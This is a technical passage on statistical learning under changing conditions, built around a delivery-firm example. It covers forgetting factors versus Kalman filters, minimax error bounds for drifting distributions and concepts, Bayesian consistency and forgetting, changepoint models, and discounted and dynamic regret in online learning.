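With several coefficients, though, even the best forgetting factor may track less well than the Kalman filter. In *Adaptive Tracking of Linear Time-Variant Systems by Extended RLS Algorithms*, Haykin, Sayed and colleagues (1997) observe that recursive least squares with forgetting is a Kalman filter for a model with no random changes in the coefficients. They conclude that a forgetting factor doesn't really equip the algorithm to track change. This conclusion is too strong for a single coefficient with a constant input, where the steady-state update is identical to that of a Kalman filter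 that assumes a random walk. But the two methods differ when the inputs provide no information about some combination of the coefficients. Uncertainty about that combination grows exponentially with a forgetting factor, which causes wind-up. The random-walk filter adds a fixed amount of uncertainty at each step, so the growth is linear.

After the firm's 1,000 non-stop trips, one delay led a learner with λ = 0.99 to raise its estimate for stops by 10 minutes. Suppose a random-walk filter starts from the same variance for that coefficient, 0.01 in units where the noise variance is 1, and adds 0.0001 per trip. The variance grows only to 0.11, and the same delay raises the estimate by about 1 minute. The estimate can still adapt if the coefficient has changed, and the longer the firm goes without a stop, the more the filter adjusts the estimate at the next one.

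This requires the firm to know roughly how fast each coefficient drifts. Haykin and colleagues tested a filter that had this knowledge against well-tuned recursive least squares and against gradient descent with a constant step size. Recursive least squares beat gradient descent under one pattern of drift and lost to it under another. The filter was best under both, but only by a small margin, and they attribute the smallness of the margin mostly to their choice of settings.

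### Change that keeps its direction

The random-walk calculation relies on steps that partly cancel. Suppose instead that roadworks spread slowly through the city, and the average trip time rises by Δ = 0.01 minutes on every trip. The steps are the same size as before, but they all go the same way. The exponential average now trails the truth by Δ times the average age of its data, which is Δ(1 − g)/g. For small g the mean squared error is

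V ≈ Δ²/g² + gr/2.

The lag term now contains 1/g² instead of 1/g. Setting the derivative to zero gives g ≈ (4Δ²/r)^(1/3), or 0.074 in this example. The best memory length falls from 100 trips to about 14, and the smallest mean squared error rises from 0.010 to 0.054. If the firm kept its memory length of 100, its estimate would lag by a full minute and have a mean squared error of 0.99.

*Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) derives the same balance for streaming ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards a prior guess. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) proves a bound that holds however the target moves. The average squared error of a learner with step size η is at most a noise term proportional to η plus the average squared movement divided by η², apart from a starting error that fades and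 constants that depend on the problem. The bound is loose for a random walk because it also covers a target that moves in the same direction at every step. In the simplest case, with the earlier values of q = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the bound on the squared lag is 1, about 200 times the true figure.

The two kinds of movement differ in how far the target travels while the learner collects data. Let δ be the typical size of a step, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and w the number of observations in the average. The calculations below ignore constant factors.

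| | Random walk | Steps in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved in w steps | δ√w | δw |
| Noise left after averaging | σ/√w | σ/√w |
| Best memory length | σ/δ | (σ/δ)^(2/3) |
| Typical error | (σδ)^(1/2) | (σ²δ)^(1/3) |

The last row gives the typical error, not its square. Halving this error requires steps a quarter as large if the quantity follows a random walk, and an eighth as large if it moves in one direction.

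A firm that knew the rise was perfectly steady could do much better by fitting a straight line and extrapolating it, and its error would go to zero as data accumulated. Theorists who study bounded drift limit only how far the target can move in one step. The target can change direction at any time, so the learner can't assume a steady trend.

### A drifting distribution

In that theory, the learner usually has to estimate a probability distribution from samples. Suppose the firm serves K districts and wants to know what share of current orders comes from each. It sees one order at a time, and the shares change a little between orders.

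Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, measure both the change and the firm's error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If one district's share rises from 10% to 12% and another's falls from 10% to 8%, the distance is 0.02. Their simplest assumption is that consecutive distributions are at most Δ apart.

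The learner counts how many of the last w orders came from each district. The expected error then has two parts. Mazzetto and Upfal show that the statistical error, which comes from having only w samples, is at most ½√(K/w). The drift error comes from samples that belong to older distributions. An order i steps old comes from a distribution at most iΔ away from the current one, so the drift error over the whole window is at most wΔ. Balancing √(K/w) against wΔ gives

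w ≈ (K/Δ²)^(1/3), with an error of order (KΔ)^(1/3).

With K = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the window is 1,000 orders. The statistical error is at most 0.05. The average order in the window is about 500 steps old, so the drift error is also at most 0.05, and the total error is at most 0.10. If the shares drifted eight times more slowly, the window would grow to 4,000 orders and the bound on the total error would fall to 0.05. The formulas match the right-hand column of the table above, with K in place of σ².

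A limit on how much a distribution changes at each step can greatly overstate how far it drifts over time. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a distribution in which most of the probability never moves and a small part, of size Δ, is reshuffled among the outcomes at every step. Distributions a million steps apart may differ by Δ, just as consecutive ones may, because the changes don't build up. A learner that knows this can reduce its error to order Δ, or 0.0001 in the example, though it would need about a billion orders to do so.

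Their general theorem therefore uses a limit on the distance between each past distribution and the current one. The best window is the longest for which this limit, at the oldest sample, is no more than √(K/w). Suppose the limit grows as iᵅΔ, for some α between 0 and 1. The theorem then gives an error of order

K^(α/(2α+1)) · Δ^(1/(2α+1)).

At α = 1, this is the cube root again. At α = 1/2, where the distance grows as in a random walk, it is K^(1/4) · Δ^(1/2), which matches the random-walk column of the table. The paper prints the exponent on K as 1/(2α+1), which agrees with the theorem only at α = 1.

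### Why no learner can do better

The window argument gives an upper bound on the error of one simple method. Another method might make better use of older data, so Mazzetto and Upfal also prove a lower bound on the error of every possible learner. Their proof uses a set of histories that are too similar to tell apart but end in different places.

In the districts example, all ten districts have equal shares until the last 1,000 orders. The districts form five pairs. Within each pair, the shares either stay equal or shift slowly from the first district to the second until the present. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible histories, all within the drift limit. The shares before the last 1,000 orders are the same in every history, so older orders don't help the firm tell the histories apart, however many it has stored.

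The firm must decide which pairs have shifted. For each pair, the proof compares two histories that differ only in that pair and shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is at most 2, however large K or small Δ is. This divergence measures how much evidence the data provide for one history over the other. With so little evidence, any method must sometimes be wrong about each pair, and each mistake adds to the final error.

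The bound is tight because the histories split at the worst moment for the firm, one optimal window ago. If they had split earlier, they would now be further apart and mistakes would be larger, but the firm would have more evidence to tell them apart. A later split would have the opposite effects. This balance therefore sets both the best memory length and the limit on what any learner can achieve.

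The upper and lower bounds depend on K and Δ in the same way, but their constants differ. The lower bound on the error is wΔ/(16e²), where w is the best window. In the example, this is about 0.0008, while the upper bound is 0.10, more than a hundred times larger. The bounds show that the error must scale as the cube root of the drift, but they don't determine the constant factor.

This argument makes the problem hard at only one moment, but a second construction by Mazzetto and Upfal shows that the long-run average error is also of order (KΔ)^(1/3), provided Δ is below 1/K. They divide time into blocks that each start and end with equal shares, so that what happened in one block doesn't help in the next, and they choose a hard block every time. For any learner, even one that knows the drift limit exactly, runs indefinitely and has unlimited computing power, there is a drifting sequence on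 which its average error never falls below this level. Actual data may be easier, since the bound concerns the worst sequence that the drift limit allows.

### Labels with and without noise

These results grew out of work on classification. *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples* (Helmbold and Long, 1991) studies a learner that must answer yes-or-no questions while the correct rule slowly changes. The fuller account, *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994), compares the learner to Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for 20 years and wakes to a changed world. In their version, he wakes briefly from time to time, answers one question, hears the correct answer and goes back to sleep. Helmbold and Long ask how long he can nap without losing touch with the world.

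Helmbold and Long's algorithm keeps only recent examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. Let d be the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Helmbold and Long show that the algorithm can keep the probability of a mistake below ε when the drift per example is at most about ε²/d, up to a logarithmic factor. For two common kinds of rule, half-spaces and axis-aligned boxes, they prove that no algorithm can do this when the drift exceeds a constant times ε²/d.

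Solving for the error gives about √(dΔ), which is better than the cube root for noisy labels because the labels in this model contain no noise. Any disagreement between a recent label and the current rule must come from drift, so the statistical error shrinks like d/w instead of √(d/w). Balancing d/w against wΔ gives a window of √(d/Δ) and an error of √(dΔ). With d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the error is about 0.03 from some 300 examples, compared with 0.10 from 1,000 when the labels are noisy. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) reports that Long later removed the logarithmic factor. It also extends the analysis to drift whose speed varies and gives a method that chooses its window from the data.

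Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, also let the distribution of the examples change, and included the case where examples and labels come from a joint distribution, so that even the best rule may make mistakes. For that case, Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, showed that a learner can stay within ε of the best rule if the drift is below about ε³/d, again up to a logarithmic factor, and that no such guarantee is possible for larger drift, which is the cube-root law in another form. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the tolerable drift is about 10⁻⁵ per example with clean labels and 10⁻⁷ with noisy ones, ignoring constants. Mazzetto and Upfal show that their lower bound for K outcomes also applies to noisy classification with VC dimension K, which gives Barve and Long's limit as a special case.

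### Observing more often

The lower bounds hold for a fixed amount of drift per observation. If that amount falls, the error can fall too, and it goes to zero if the drift dies out. A learner can also reduce the drift per observation by sampling faster. If district shares change at a certain rate per day, a firm that sees eight times as many orders per day has one-eighth as much drift between orders, and its error bound halves. For a quantity that follows a random walk in time, halving the typical error takes sixteen times as many observations per day, because the variance of each step is proportional to the interval between observations, and the error is proportional to the fourth root of that interval. For a quantity that doesn't change, halving the error takes four times as many observations.

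## Does a learner that reasons correctly about change forget?

A Kalman filter gives last month's trips almost no weight, yet if its model of the drift is right, no other method forecasts better. Whether the filter has forgotten those trips depends on the definition of forgetting. Sanati and colleagues propose that a learner forgets if training on data drawn from its own predictions changes those predictions on average. Such data contain no new information for the learner, so any systematic change is a loss. This definition does not involve the weight on old data or the score on old tasks.

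Suppose the delivery firm wants to know the probability θ that a delivery arrives on time. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. After each delivery, it multiplies the probability of each value by the likelihood, the probability of the observed outcome given that value, and rescales the results to total 1, which gives the posterior. If the prior treats all values of θ as equally likely, after s on-time and f late deliveries the forecast probability that the next one is on time is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f).

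After two on-time deliveries, this forecast is 0.75. If we simulate the next delivery from the forecast, it is on time with probability 0.75, which raises the forecast to 0.80, and late with probability 0.25, which lowers it to 0.60. The average of the new forecasts is 0.75 · 0.80 + 0.25 · 0.60 = 0.75, so the update leaves the forecast unchanged on average.

The full definition compares distributions over whole future sequences. Let Zₜ be the learner's state, which includes its parameters and any stored data that affect its predictions. Let H be everything that happens after step t + k. A learner is k-step consistent if

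q(H | Zₜ) = E[q(H | Zₜ₊ₖ)],

where q is the learner's predictive distribution and the average E runs over k updates on simulated observations. The k-step propensity to forget is the divergence between the two sides:

Γₖ(t) = D(q(H | Zₜ) ‖ E[q(H | Zₜ₊ₖ)]).

Comparing whole sequences matters because the forecast for a single delivery can stay the same on average while the forecast for a sequence changes. Suppose the firm uses an exponential average with λ = 0.9, its forecast is 0.5, and it treats future deliveries as independent. One simulated delivery moves the forecast to 0.55 or 0.45, which still averages 0.5. But the probability of two on-time deliveries in a row rises from 0.25 to an average of (0.55² + 0.45²)/2 = 0.2525. If the firm keeps training on its own simulated deliveries, the variance of the predicted outcomes falls by 1% per step on average, and the forecast eventually approaches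 0 or 1.

Generative models also tend to degrade when trained on their own output. Sanati and colleagues call forgetting a tautological explanation for this, because the retraining is the same procedure as their test, so any resulting change in the predictions is forgetting by definition.

### The Bayesian theorem

Sanati and colleagues prove that the propensity to forget is zero for every k under exact Bayesian updating. They assume that the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly, that it averages its predictions over the posterior, and that simulated futures depend on earlier states only through the current one. They also make the technical assumptions that the probabilities exist and that the order of integration does not matter.

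The proof uses the fact that Bayes' rule divides by the probability the learner gave to the observation, while the simulation produces each observation with that same probability. The two factors cancel in the average over simulated observations, leaving the original prediction. Induction extends the result from one step to k steps.

The argument makes no assumptions about the actual environment, so the theorem holds even when the learner's model is wrong. Suppose 1,000 deliveries arrive on time, then a bridge closes and every delivery is late. A Bayesian learner that assumes a constant on-time probability θ has zero propensity to forget throughout, but it needs 1,000 late deliveries to bring its estimate down to one half. By then its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.011, so the estimate is about 45 standard deviations from the true value of zero.

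Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022), in *BAM*, warn about this kind of misplaced confidence. They argue that the posterior's variance falls on average as data accumulate, whatever their distribution. This is true when the learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution with known noise, but in general it requires the data to follow the learner's predictions. In the delivery example, the first late delivery doubles the variance, but the posterior still adapts far too slowly.

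A learner that ignores all data also has zero propensity to forget. Sanati and colleagues leave open whether exact Bayesian updating is the only other rule with this property.

### Measuring the propensity in neural networks

Gradient descent generally fails the consistency condition. To estimate the size of the failure, Sanati and colleagues made 1,000 copies of a network and trained each for 40 steps on labels sampled from its own predictions. They then compared the copies' average predictions with the original's.

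In one experiment, a network with ten hidden units learned two classification tasks in succession, each with 100 training points from two interlocking crescents. Across four runs, the propensity to forget rose sharply when the task changed. It was also above zero in experiments where the data distribution never changed, such as fitting a curve to 40 noisy points from a sine wave.

In the curve-fitting experiment, the propensity to forget rose with momentum, a setting that carries part of each weight change over into the next. Training was most efficient at a momentum of 0.9, where the propensity was higher than at lower settings. Efficiency was the inverse of the area under the training loss curve. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, convolutional networks had a higher propensity to forget than simpler models but also classified more accurately.

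Sanati and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of forgetting helps approximate learners. Their experiments show that the fastest training need not have the least forgetting, but they do not isolate the effect of forgetting, because momentum and architecture also influence learning in other ways. Larger batches reduced forgetting and made training more efficient, though forgetting leveled off above zero at a batch of about ten points, a quarter of the data.

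### Tempering the posterior

A Bayesian learner can discount old data by tempering its posterior before each new observation:

next prior ∝ (last posterior)^λ · (original prior)^(1−λ).

*Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* (Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) derives this rule for a learner that doesn't know how the parameters change, only that their new distribution lies within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the last posterior. To avoid understating its uncertainty, the learner picks the distribution within that limit that is closest to an uninformative prior. This distribution has the form above, and a looser limit gives a smaller λ.

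A posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihoods of the data, so repeated tempering keeps the prior at full strength and raises the likelihood of an observation i steps old to the power λⁱ. Masegosa and colleagues show that this is equivalent to repeatedly using power priors, which statisticians use to give historical data partial weight in a new analysis.

The firm's uniform prior is a Beta distribution with parameters (1, 1). Each on-time delivery adds 1 to the first parameter, and each late delivery adds 1 to the second. Tempering multiplies the excess of each parameter over 1 by λ. With λ = 0.9, the total evidence n becomes 0.9n + 1 at each step and levels off at 10 pseudo-observations, which is the memory length h. When data arrive in batches, the limit is the batch size divided by 1 − λ.

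| Late deliveries in a row | Estimate with λ = 0.9, after a long on-time run | Estimate without forgetting, after 1,000 on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.917 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.998 |
| 7 | 0.482 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 0.185 | 0.979 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.500 |

The on-time evidence halves in 6.6 deliveries, so the seventh late delivery takes the estimate below one half. But the same decay keeps the estimate from ever exceeding 11/12. Even if the firm is on time 99.9% of the time, the tempered learner will always put the chance of a late delivery at 8% or more.

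A single λ also makes the evidence about all parameters fade at the same rate. Casado and Pérez (2022), in *Dirichlet process mixture models for non-stationary data streams*, sort streaming data into clusters and give each its own forgetting factor, so the model can retain evidence about a stable cluster while adapting another.

### The drift that a forgetting factor assumes

In regression, a forgetting factor amounts to an assumption about how the coefficients drift. Let P be the covariance matrix after the last update. Before the next observation, a Kalman filter adds process noise Σ to allow for drift, which gives P + Σ. Recursive least squares instead multiplies the information P⁻¹ by λ, which turns the covariance into P/λ. Setting the two equal gives

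Σ = (1/λ − 1)P.

The remaining steps of the two methods are the same. Lai and Bernstein (2024) use this argument in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms* to show that recursive least squares with a forgetting factor is a Kalman filter with process noise Σ. They also derive the corresponding noise for several other forgetting methods.

The implied model is reasonable for one coefficient with a constant input. With λ = 0.99 and a noise variance of 1, Σ settles at about 0.0001 per trip, the same drift as in the trip-time example.

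With several coefficients, the assumed drift depends on what the learner happens to measure. As wind-up inflates the variance for the stop coefficient over the firm's 1,000 non-stop trips, Σ grows in proportion. The learner in effect assumes that the time per stop typically changes by 0.01 minutes between trips at the start, and by 1.5 minutes at the end. This increase comes only from the lack of new data on stops, which have not become more erratic. Similarly, when learning begins with a vague initial guess, the implied drift is large at first and shrinks as data accumulate, even if the real drift is constant.

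Directional forgetting has the opposite flaw. In one version that Lai and Bernstein analyze, the implied noise lies entirely along the latest input, so a coefficient can't drift while it is unobserved. Covariance resetting implies that coefficients don't drift between resets and that uncertainty suddenly increases at each one.

An alternative is to state the model of change explicitly. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2026), in *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes*, describe "back-to-prior" forgetting, in which each coefficient follows

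θₜ = √λ · θₜ₋₁ + noise of variance (1 − λ)σ²,

where σ² is the prior variance and the prior mean is zero. Without new data, the variance approaches σ² and goes no further. The table compares three models on the non-stop trips, starting from an estimate of 5 minutes per stop with a variance of 0.01. Both forgetting factors are 0.99, the random walk adds 0.0001 per trip, and σ² is 0.1.

| Model of change | Variance after 100 trips | Variance after 1,000 trips | Estimate after 1,000 trips |
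|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting factor | 0.027 | 232 | 5 minutes |
| Random walk | 0.020 | 0.11 | 5 minutes |
| Back to prior | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.03 minutes |

Back-to-prior forgetting avoids wind-up, but it also discards the estimate. That suits a quantity that fluctuates around a known level. It is a poor model of the time per stop, which shouldn't be expected to drift towards zero just because the firm's vans are no longer making stops. Centering the prior on 5 minutes would solve the problem here, but only because the firm already knows the answer.

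A forgetting factor can also compensate for events that the drift model omits. Lai and Bernstein simulated a weight on a spring that bounced off a wall four times. They tracked it with a Kalman filter whose model left out the wall, and added a forgetting factor that could drop from 1 to 0.5 after large errors. The factor fell briefly after each collision, and immediately afterwards the filter estimated position and speed better than the ordinary filter did.

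### Sudden breaks and old regimes

Changepoint models assume that change is normally sudden. In the best-known version, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, the parameters stay constant between breaks and are drawn again from the prior at each break. Data from before a break therefore provide no information about the current parameters.

Suppose the firm expects a break once in 100 deliveries, and a late delivery follows 1,000 on-time ones. Consider only whether a break occurred just before the late delivery. If it did, the chance of lateness was 1/2. If it didn't, the chance was 1/1,002. The probability of a break therefore rises from 1% to

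(0.01 · 1/2)/(0.01 · 1/2 + 0.99 · 1/1,002) = 84%.

Averaging over both possibilities lowers the estimated on-time rate to 0.44 after one late delivery, whereas the tempered learner's estimate falls below one half only after seven. The faster drop works very well if the bridge has closed, but it is a large overreaction if the van had a flat tire.

When the bridge reopens, a changepoint learner has to relearn the old on-time rate from scratch. Nassar and colleagues' Bayes with Adaptive Memory (BAM) can reuse what it learned before. It stores past batches of data and gives each a weight of 0 or 1. When a new batch arrives, BAM searches for the set of stored batches that best predicts it, combines that set with the original prior, and updates on the new data. A batch with weight 0 stays in storage, so BAM can select it again later, whereas a forgetting factor permanently reduces the weight of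 old data.

Nassar and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that had to swing a pole upright while gravity changed. The settings were 9.81, 11.15, 3.72, 11.15, 3.72 and 9.81, with 15 attempts at each. BAM learned each setting from scratch the first time. When a setting returned, BAM quickly recovered its earlier performance, while a learner that restarted at every change needed several attempts to do so. In a version without notice of the changes, BAM also recovered faster than a changepoint method.

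They also trained a linear classifier on 32 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a random angle. For each of eight new sets, BAM used ten labeled examples to choose which training sets to rely on. It classified 71.8% of the test digits correctly, compared with 55% for the same kind of classifier trained on all 32 sets. Part of this gain may come from the ten labeled examples of each new rotation, which the other classifier didn't use.

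BAM's storage grows with the number of batches, a problem Nassar and colleagues leave to future work. The number of possible selections of past batches doubles with each new batch, so they use a greedy search that may miss the best selection.

### Discounting old data without forgetting

A learner can discount old data and still be consistent in Sanati and colleagues' sense. The Kalman filter for the trip-time random walk, where the noise variance is 1 and the drift adds 0.0001 per trip, gives a trip 100 steps old only 37% of the weight of the newest one. Just before a trip, the variance of its estimate is 0.01005. Its forecast for the trip after that has a variance of 0.01005 + 0.0001 + 1, which allows for one step of drift. If the filter first updates on a simulated trip, the variance of its estimate returns to 0.01005 by the next trip, but the estimate has moved by a random amount with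 variance 0.0001. The total variance of the forecast is the same either way, so the filter passes the consistency test.

The Bayesian theorem applies here if the unknown is the whole path of the average trip time, not just its present value. Exact inference about that path never loses information. Older trips get less weight in the estimate of the present average because they are less informative about it.

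A firm could run the same updates while assuming that the average is constant. Its forecasts for later trips would then leave out the drift, and each simulated update would add 0.0001 to their variance. This learner forgets, though very slowly. Both learners give every past trip the same weight and make the same estimate, and they differ only in their forecasts. We therefore can't infer a learner's propensity to forget from λ.

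Tempering falls between these cases, because no fixed rule for how θ changes can reproduce it exactly. Applying such a rule to a mixture of two distributions gives the same result as applying it to each one and then mixing the results in the same proportions. For tempering, this can fail. The uniform distribution, for example, is an equal mixture of Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2). Tempering with λ = 0.9 leaves the uniform distribution unchanged but turns the other two into Beta(1.9, 1) and Beta(1, 1.9), whose equal mixture is not uniform.

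The resulting inconsistency can be small. After a long on-time run, the tempered learner's forecast for the next delivery is 0.909. If it first updates on a simulated outcome for that delivery, its forecast for the following delivery averages 0.902. A learner that expected no change would forecast 0.909 for the following delivery, which differs from the tempered learner's average by 0.007. A learner that allowed for change by tempering twice would forecast 0.901, which differs by less than 0.001.

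Consistency does not guarantee that old knowledge survives. A changepoint learner that exactly tracks the probability of every possible break has zero propensity to forget, yet it must relearn the old on-time rate when the bridge reopens. BAM can recover the old rate from storage, but the theorem doesn't cover BAM because BAM uses the new data twice, first to choose its memories and then to update its estimate.

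## What can be guaranteed if the environment may change in any way?

The random-walk and bounded-drift results assume limits on how the target can move. Adversarial models of online learning drop these limits and allow any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent designs to defeat the learner's algorithm. No algorithm can guarantee accurate forecasts under these conditions, because the outcomes may be as unpredictable as coin flips. A learner can only be guaranteed to do almost as well as some comparison strategy.

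The standard model does restrict the choices and the losses. The learner picks xₜ from a convex set of diameter D, so no two points in it are more than D apart. Each loss function ℓₜ is convex, and its gradient never exceeds G in size. If the delivery firm's forecasts must lie between 15 and 45 minutes and its loss is the absolute error in minutes, then D = 30 and G = 1.

### Three kinds of regret

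Three versions of regret suit environments where no fixed choice does well over the whole run.

| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted regret | Σ λᵀ⁻ᵗ[ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u)] | Doing about as well on recent rounds as a fixed choice that suits them |
| Dynamic regret | Σ [ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(uₜ)] | Keeping up with a moving choice over the whole run |
| Strongly adaptive regret | Σ [ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u)] over the rounds of an interval, for every interval and every u | Doing well on every stretch of rounds, wherever it starts and ends |

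A comparator that could move freely would match every outcome, so bounds on dynamic regret depend on its path length, P = Σ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖, where uₜ is the comparator at step t.

In the bridge example, 100 trips take 20 minutes each and the next ten take 35. A firm that always forecasts 20 minutes has zero ordinary regret, because 20 is the best fixed forecast. Its dynamic regret is 150 against a comparator that switches from 20 to 35 when the bridge closes and so has a path length of 15. On the interval of the last ten trips, its regret against a forecast of 35 is also 150. With λ = 0.9, its discounted regret against a constant 35 is about 45, because the last ten trips have a total weight of 6.5 and the earlier ones have 3.5.

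### What a constant step size guarantees

Gradient descent with a constant step size η moves from xₜ to xₜ − ηgₜ, where gₜ is the gradient of the loss at xₜ. If the new point falls outside the allowed set, the learner takes the nearest point inside it. For absolute error, the firm raises its forecast by η minutes after an underestimate and lowers it by the same amount after an overestimate.

Zhang, Bombara and Yang (2024), in *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning*, prove that this simple rule has discounted regret of order DG√H, where H = 1/(1 − λ²). The proof starts from convexity, which implies that ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u) is at most gₜᵀ(xₜ − u). Expanding the squared distance from xₜ₊₁ to u then gives

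gₜᵀ(xₜ − u) ≤ [‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖²]/(2η) + ηG²/2.

The next step is to multiply each round by λᵀ⁻ᵗ and add them up. Without discounting, the squared distances would cancel between neighboring rounds. With discounting, a fraction 1 − λ of each remains, but the coefficients of all the remaining distances sum to 1. Since no squared distance exceeds D², this part is at most D²/(2η). The gradient terms have a total weight of at most h, so

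discounted regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²h/2.

The best step size is η = D/(G√h), which gives a bound of DG√h. This is of the same order as DG√H, because H is always between h/2 and h. The step size is larger than the one for squared error, where a memory length of h corresponds to η = 1/h.

With λ = 0.99, H is about 50 and the total weight is 100. The bound on average weighted regret is therefore √50/100 ≈ 0.07 times DG if we ignore constants, and 0.10 times DG with the constant from the proof. For the firm, this is 3 minutes. If some fixed forecast has a weighted average error of 4 minutes on recent trips, the firm's average error is at most 7 minutes, however the trip times change.

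No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose each trip takes either 15 or 45 minutes, depending on a coin flip. Every allowed forecast has an expected error of 15 minutes. In hindsight, though, one outcome will have had more weight, so always forecasting that outcome would have given a smaller average error. The discounted sum of coin flips has variance H = 1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …, so this advantage is typically of order √H. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound implies that for any algorithm, some sequence of this kind produces an average weighted regret of at least 0.75 minutes, a quarter of the upper bound.

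The ratio √H/h is also one over the square root of the effective sample size, (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). It falls from 0.23 at λ = 0.9 to 0.022 at λ = 0.999, so a longer memory gives a tighter guarantee. But the comparator must then do well over a longer stretch, which is harder when the environment changes.

The same proof gives a bound of DG(√h + L/√h)/2 for any interval of L rounds. With h = 100, the bound is 10·DG for an interval of 100 rounds, which matches the best possible order, DG√L. For an interval of 10,000 rounds, it is 505·DG, about five times DG√L. A strongly adaptive learner must achieve the order DG√L on intervals of every length, and existing methods do this by running many learners in parallel.

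Zhang and colleagues compared a strongly adaptive method with a discounted one on images whose quality varied over time. For each image, the methods had to produce a set of labels, and the set had to contain the correct label 90% of the time. On the worst stretch of 100 images, the discounted method missed this target by 8 percentage points and the strongly adaptive method by 10. The strongly adaptive method also took about ten times as long to run. But the discounted method was only one point better than its own undiscounted version, and a simplified version with no performance guarantee did slightly better than all of them.

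### Forgetting the data but keeping the starting point

The constant-step rule needs D and G in advance, and its guarantee does not improve when the gradients are small. Zhang and colleagues address this by rescaling the gradients, which turns an algorithm for ordinary regret into one for discounted regret. In round t, the learner multiplies the gradient by λ⁻⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ before passing it to the ordinary algorithm. With λ = 0.99, the gradient in round 101 counts 2.7 times as much as the one in round 1. The algorithm's ordinary regret on the rescaled gradients, multiplied by λᵀ⁻¹, bounds its discounted regret.

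The inflated gradients grow without limit, so the ordinary algorithm must work without a bound on them set in advance. AdaGrad, a form of gradient descent that sets its step size from the gradients seen so far, does. After rescaling, its step size in round t is D/√Vₜ, where Vₜ is the sum of past squared gradients, with each one's weight shrinking by a factor of λ² per round. Its discounted regret is at most 1.5·D√V_T. If the gradients are all a tenth of G, this bound is a tenth of its worst-case value, and the algorithm does not require G as an input.

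The learner still needs D, and the bound is the same whether the learner starts near a good choice or far from one. Zhang and colleagues replace D with the distance from the starting point x* to the comparator, which adds logarithmic factors to the bound. Their method needs no bound on the distance or the gradients, but the guarantee includes an extra term that is small only if the learner's choices stay stable. If the firm starts at 20 minutes and the best recent forecast is 23, the distance to the comparator is 3, while D is 30.

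This requires regularization, a permanent pull towards the starting point. In its simplest form, the learner uses

xₜ₊₁ = x* − c(gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …).

The influence of old gradients decays, but x* always keeps its full weight. Suppose the firm starts at 20 minutes, and a closed bridge has raised its forecast to 35. For many trips afterwards, customers do not care when their parcels arrive, so every loss and gradient is zero. With λ = 0.99, the regularized forecast moves halfway back to 20 within 69 trips, while ordinary gradient descent stays at 35. In recursive least squares with forgetting, by contrast, the pull towards the initial guess fades as fast as the influence of the data.

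When x* is zero, this rule is identical to gradient descent with weight decay, where each step shrinks the old weights by a factor of λ. Pulling the weights back toward their starting point helps when the model had good initial training and recent data are uninformative, but a poor starting point keeps biasing the forecasts.

### From discounted to dynamic regret

Discounted regret concerns performance around the present. Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues published a conversion to dynamic regret in 2024, and a short calculation shows how the two are related. Let Rₜ(u) be the discounted regret against u after round t. Since each round multiplies the old total by λ and adds the newest difference in loss,

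ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(uₜ) = Rₜ(uₜ) − λRₜ₋₁(uₜ).

Adding this over all rounds and regrouping gives

dynamic regret = (1 − λ)ΣRₜ(uₜ) + λR_T(u_T) + λΣ[Rₜ₋₁(uₜ₋₁) − Rₜ₋₁(uₜ)].

The last sum is the cost of the comparator's movement. Each move changes the comparator's loss on all remembered rounds, which have a total weight of at most h. If the losses change by at most G per unit of distance, this sum cannot exceed hGP. A learner whose discounted regret never exceeds B therefore has dynamic regret of at most

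(T/h + 1)B + hGP.

This works for any algorithm with a discounted guarantee, but the resulting bound can be loose. For gradient descent with a constant step, a direct proof replaces h in the last term with √h.

### Least squares against a moving comparator

The conversion also gives a bound for recursive least squares with a forgetting factor. Let the loss be half the squared error. Let xₜ now be the input, Aₜ the information matrix, and eₜ the learner's forecast error. The update removes a fraction qₜ = xₜᵀAₜ⁻¹xₜ of that error. Statisticians call qₜ the leverage of the observation.

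After each observation, the smallest discounted loss that any fixed coefficients could have had on the data so far equals λ times its previous value plus ½eₜ²(1 − qₜ). The learner's own loss in that round was ½eₜ², so the round adds at most ½eₜ²qₜ to its discounted regret, which is its discounted loss minus that smallest loss. The discounted regret is therefore at most the discounted sum of the terms ½eₜ²qₜ, plus a starting term that fades.

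The leverages must be small on average. At each step the learner loses a share 1/h of its information in each of d directions, and new data replace it. Over a long run, the average leverage is therefore at most about d/h. If the errors are bounded, the discounted regret averages at most order h · d/h = d. Substituting this for B gives dynamic regret of order

dT/h + hP,

plus smaller terms. The first term is the cost of repeatedly relearning d coefficients from a limited memory, and the second is the cost of remembering data from before the comparator moved. They are equal at h = √(dT/P), where each is √(dTP).

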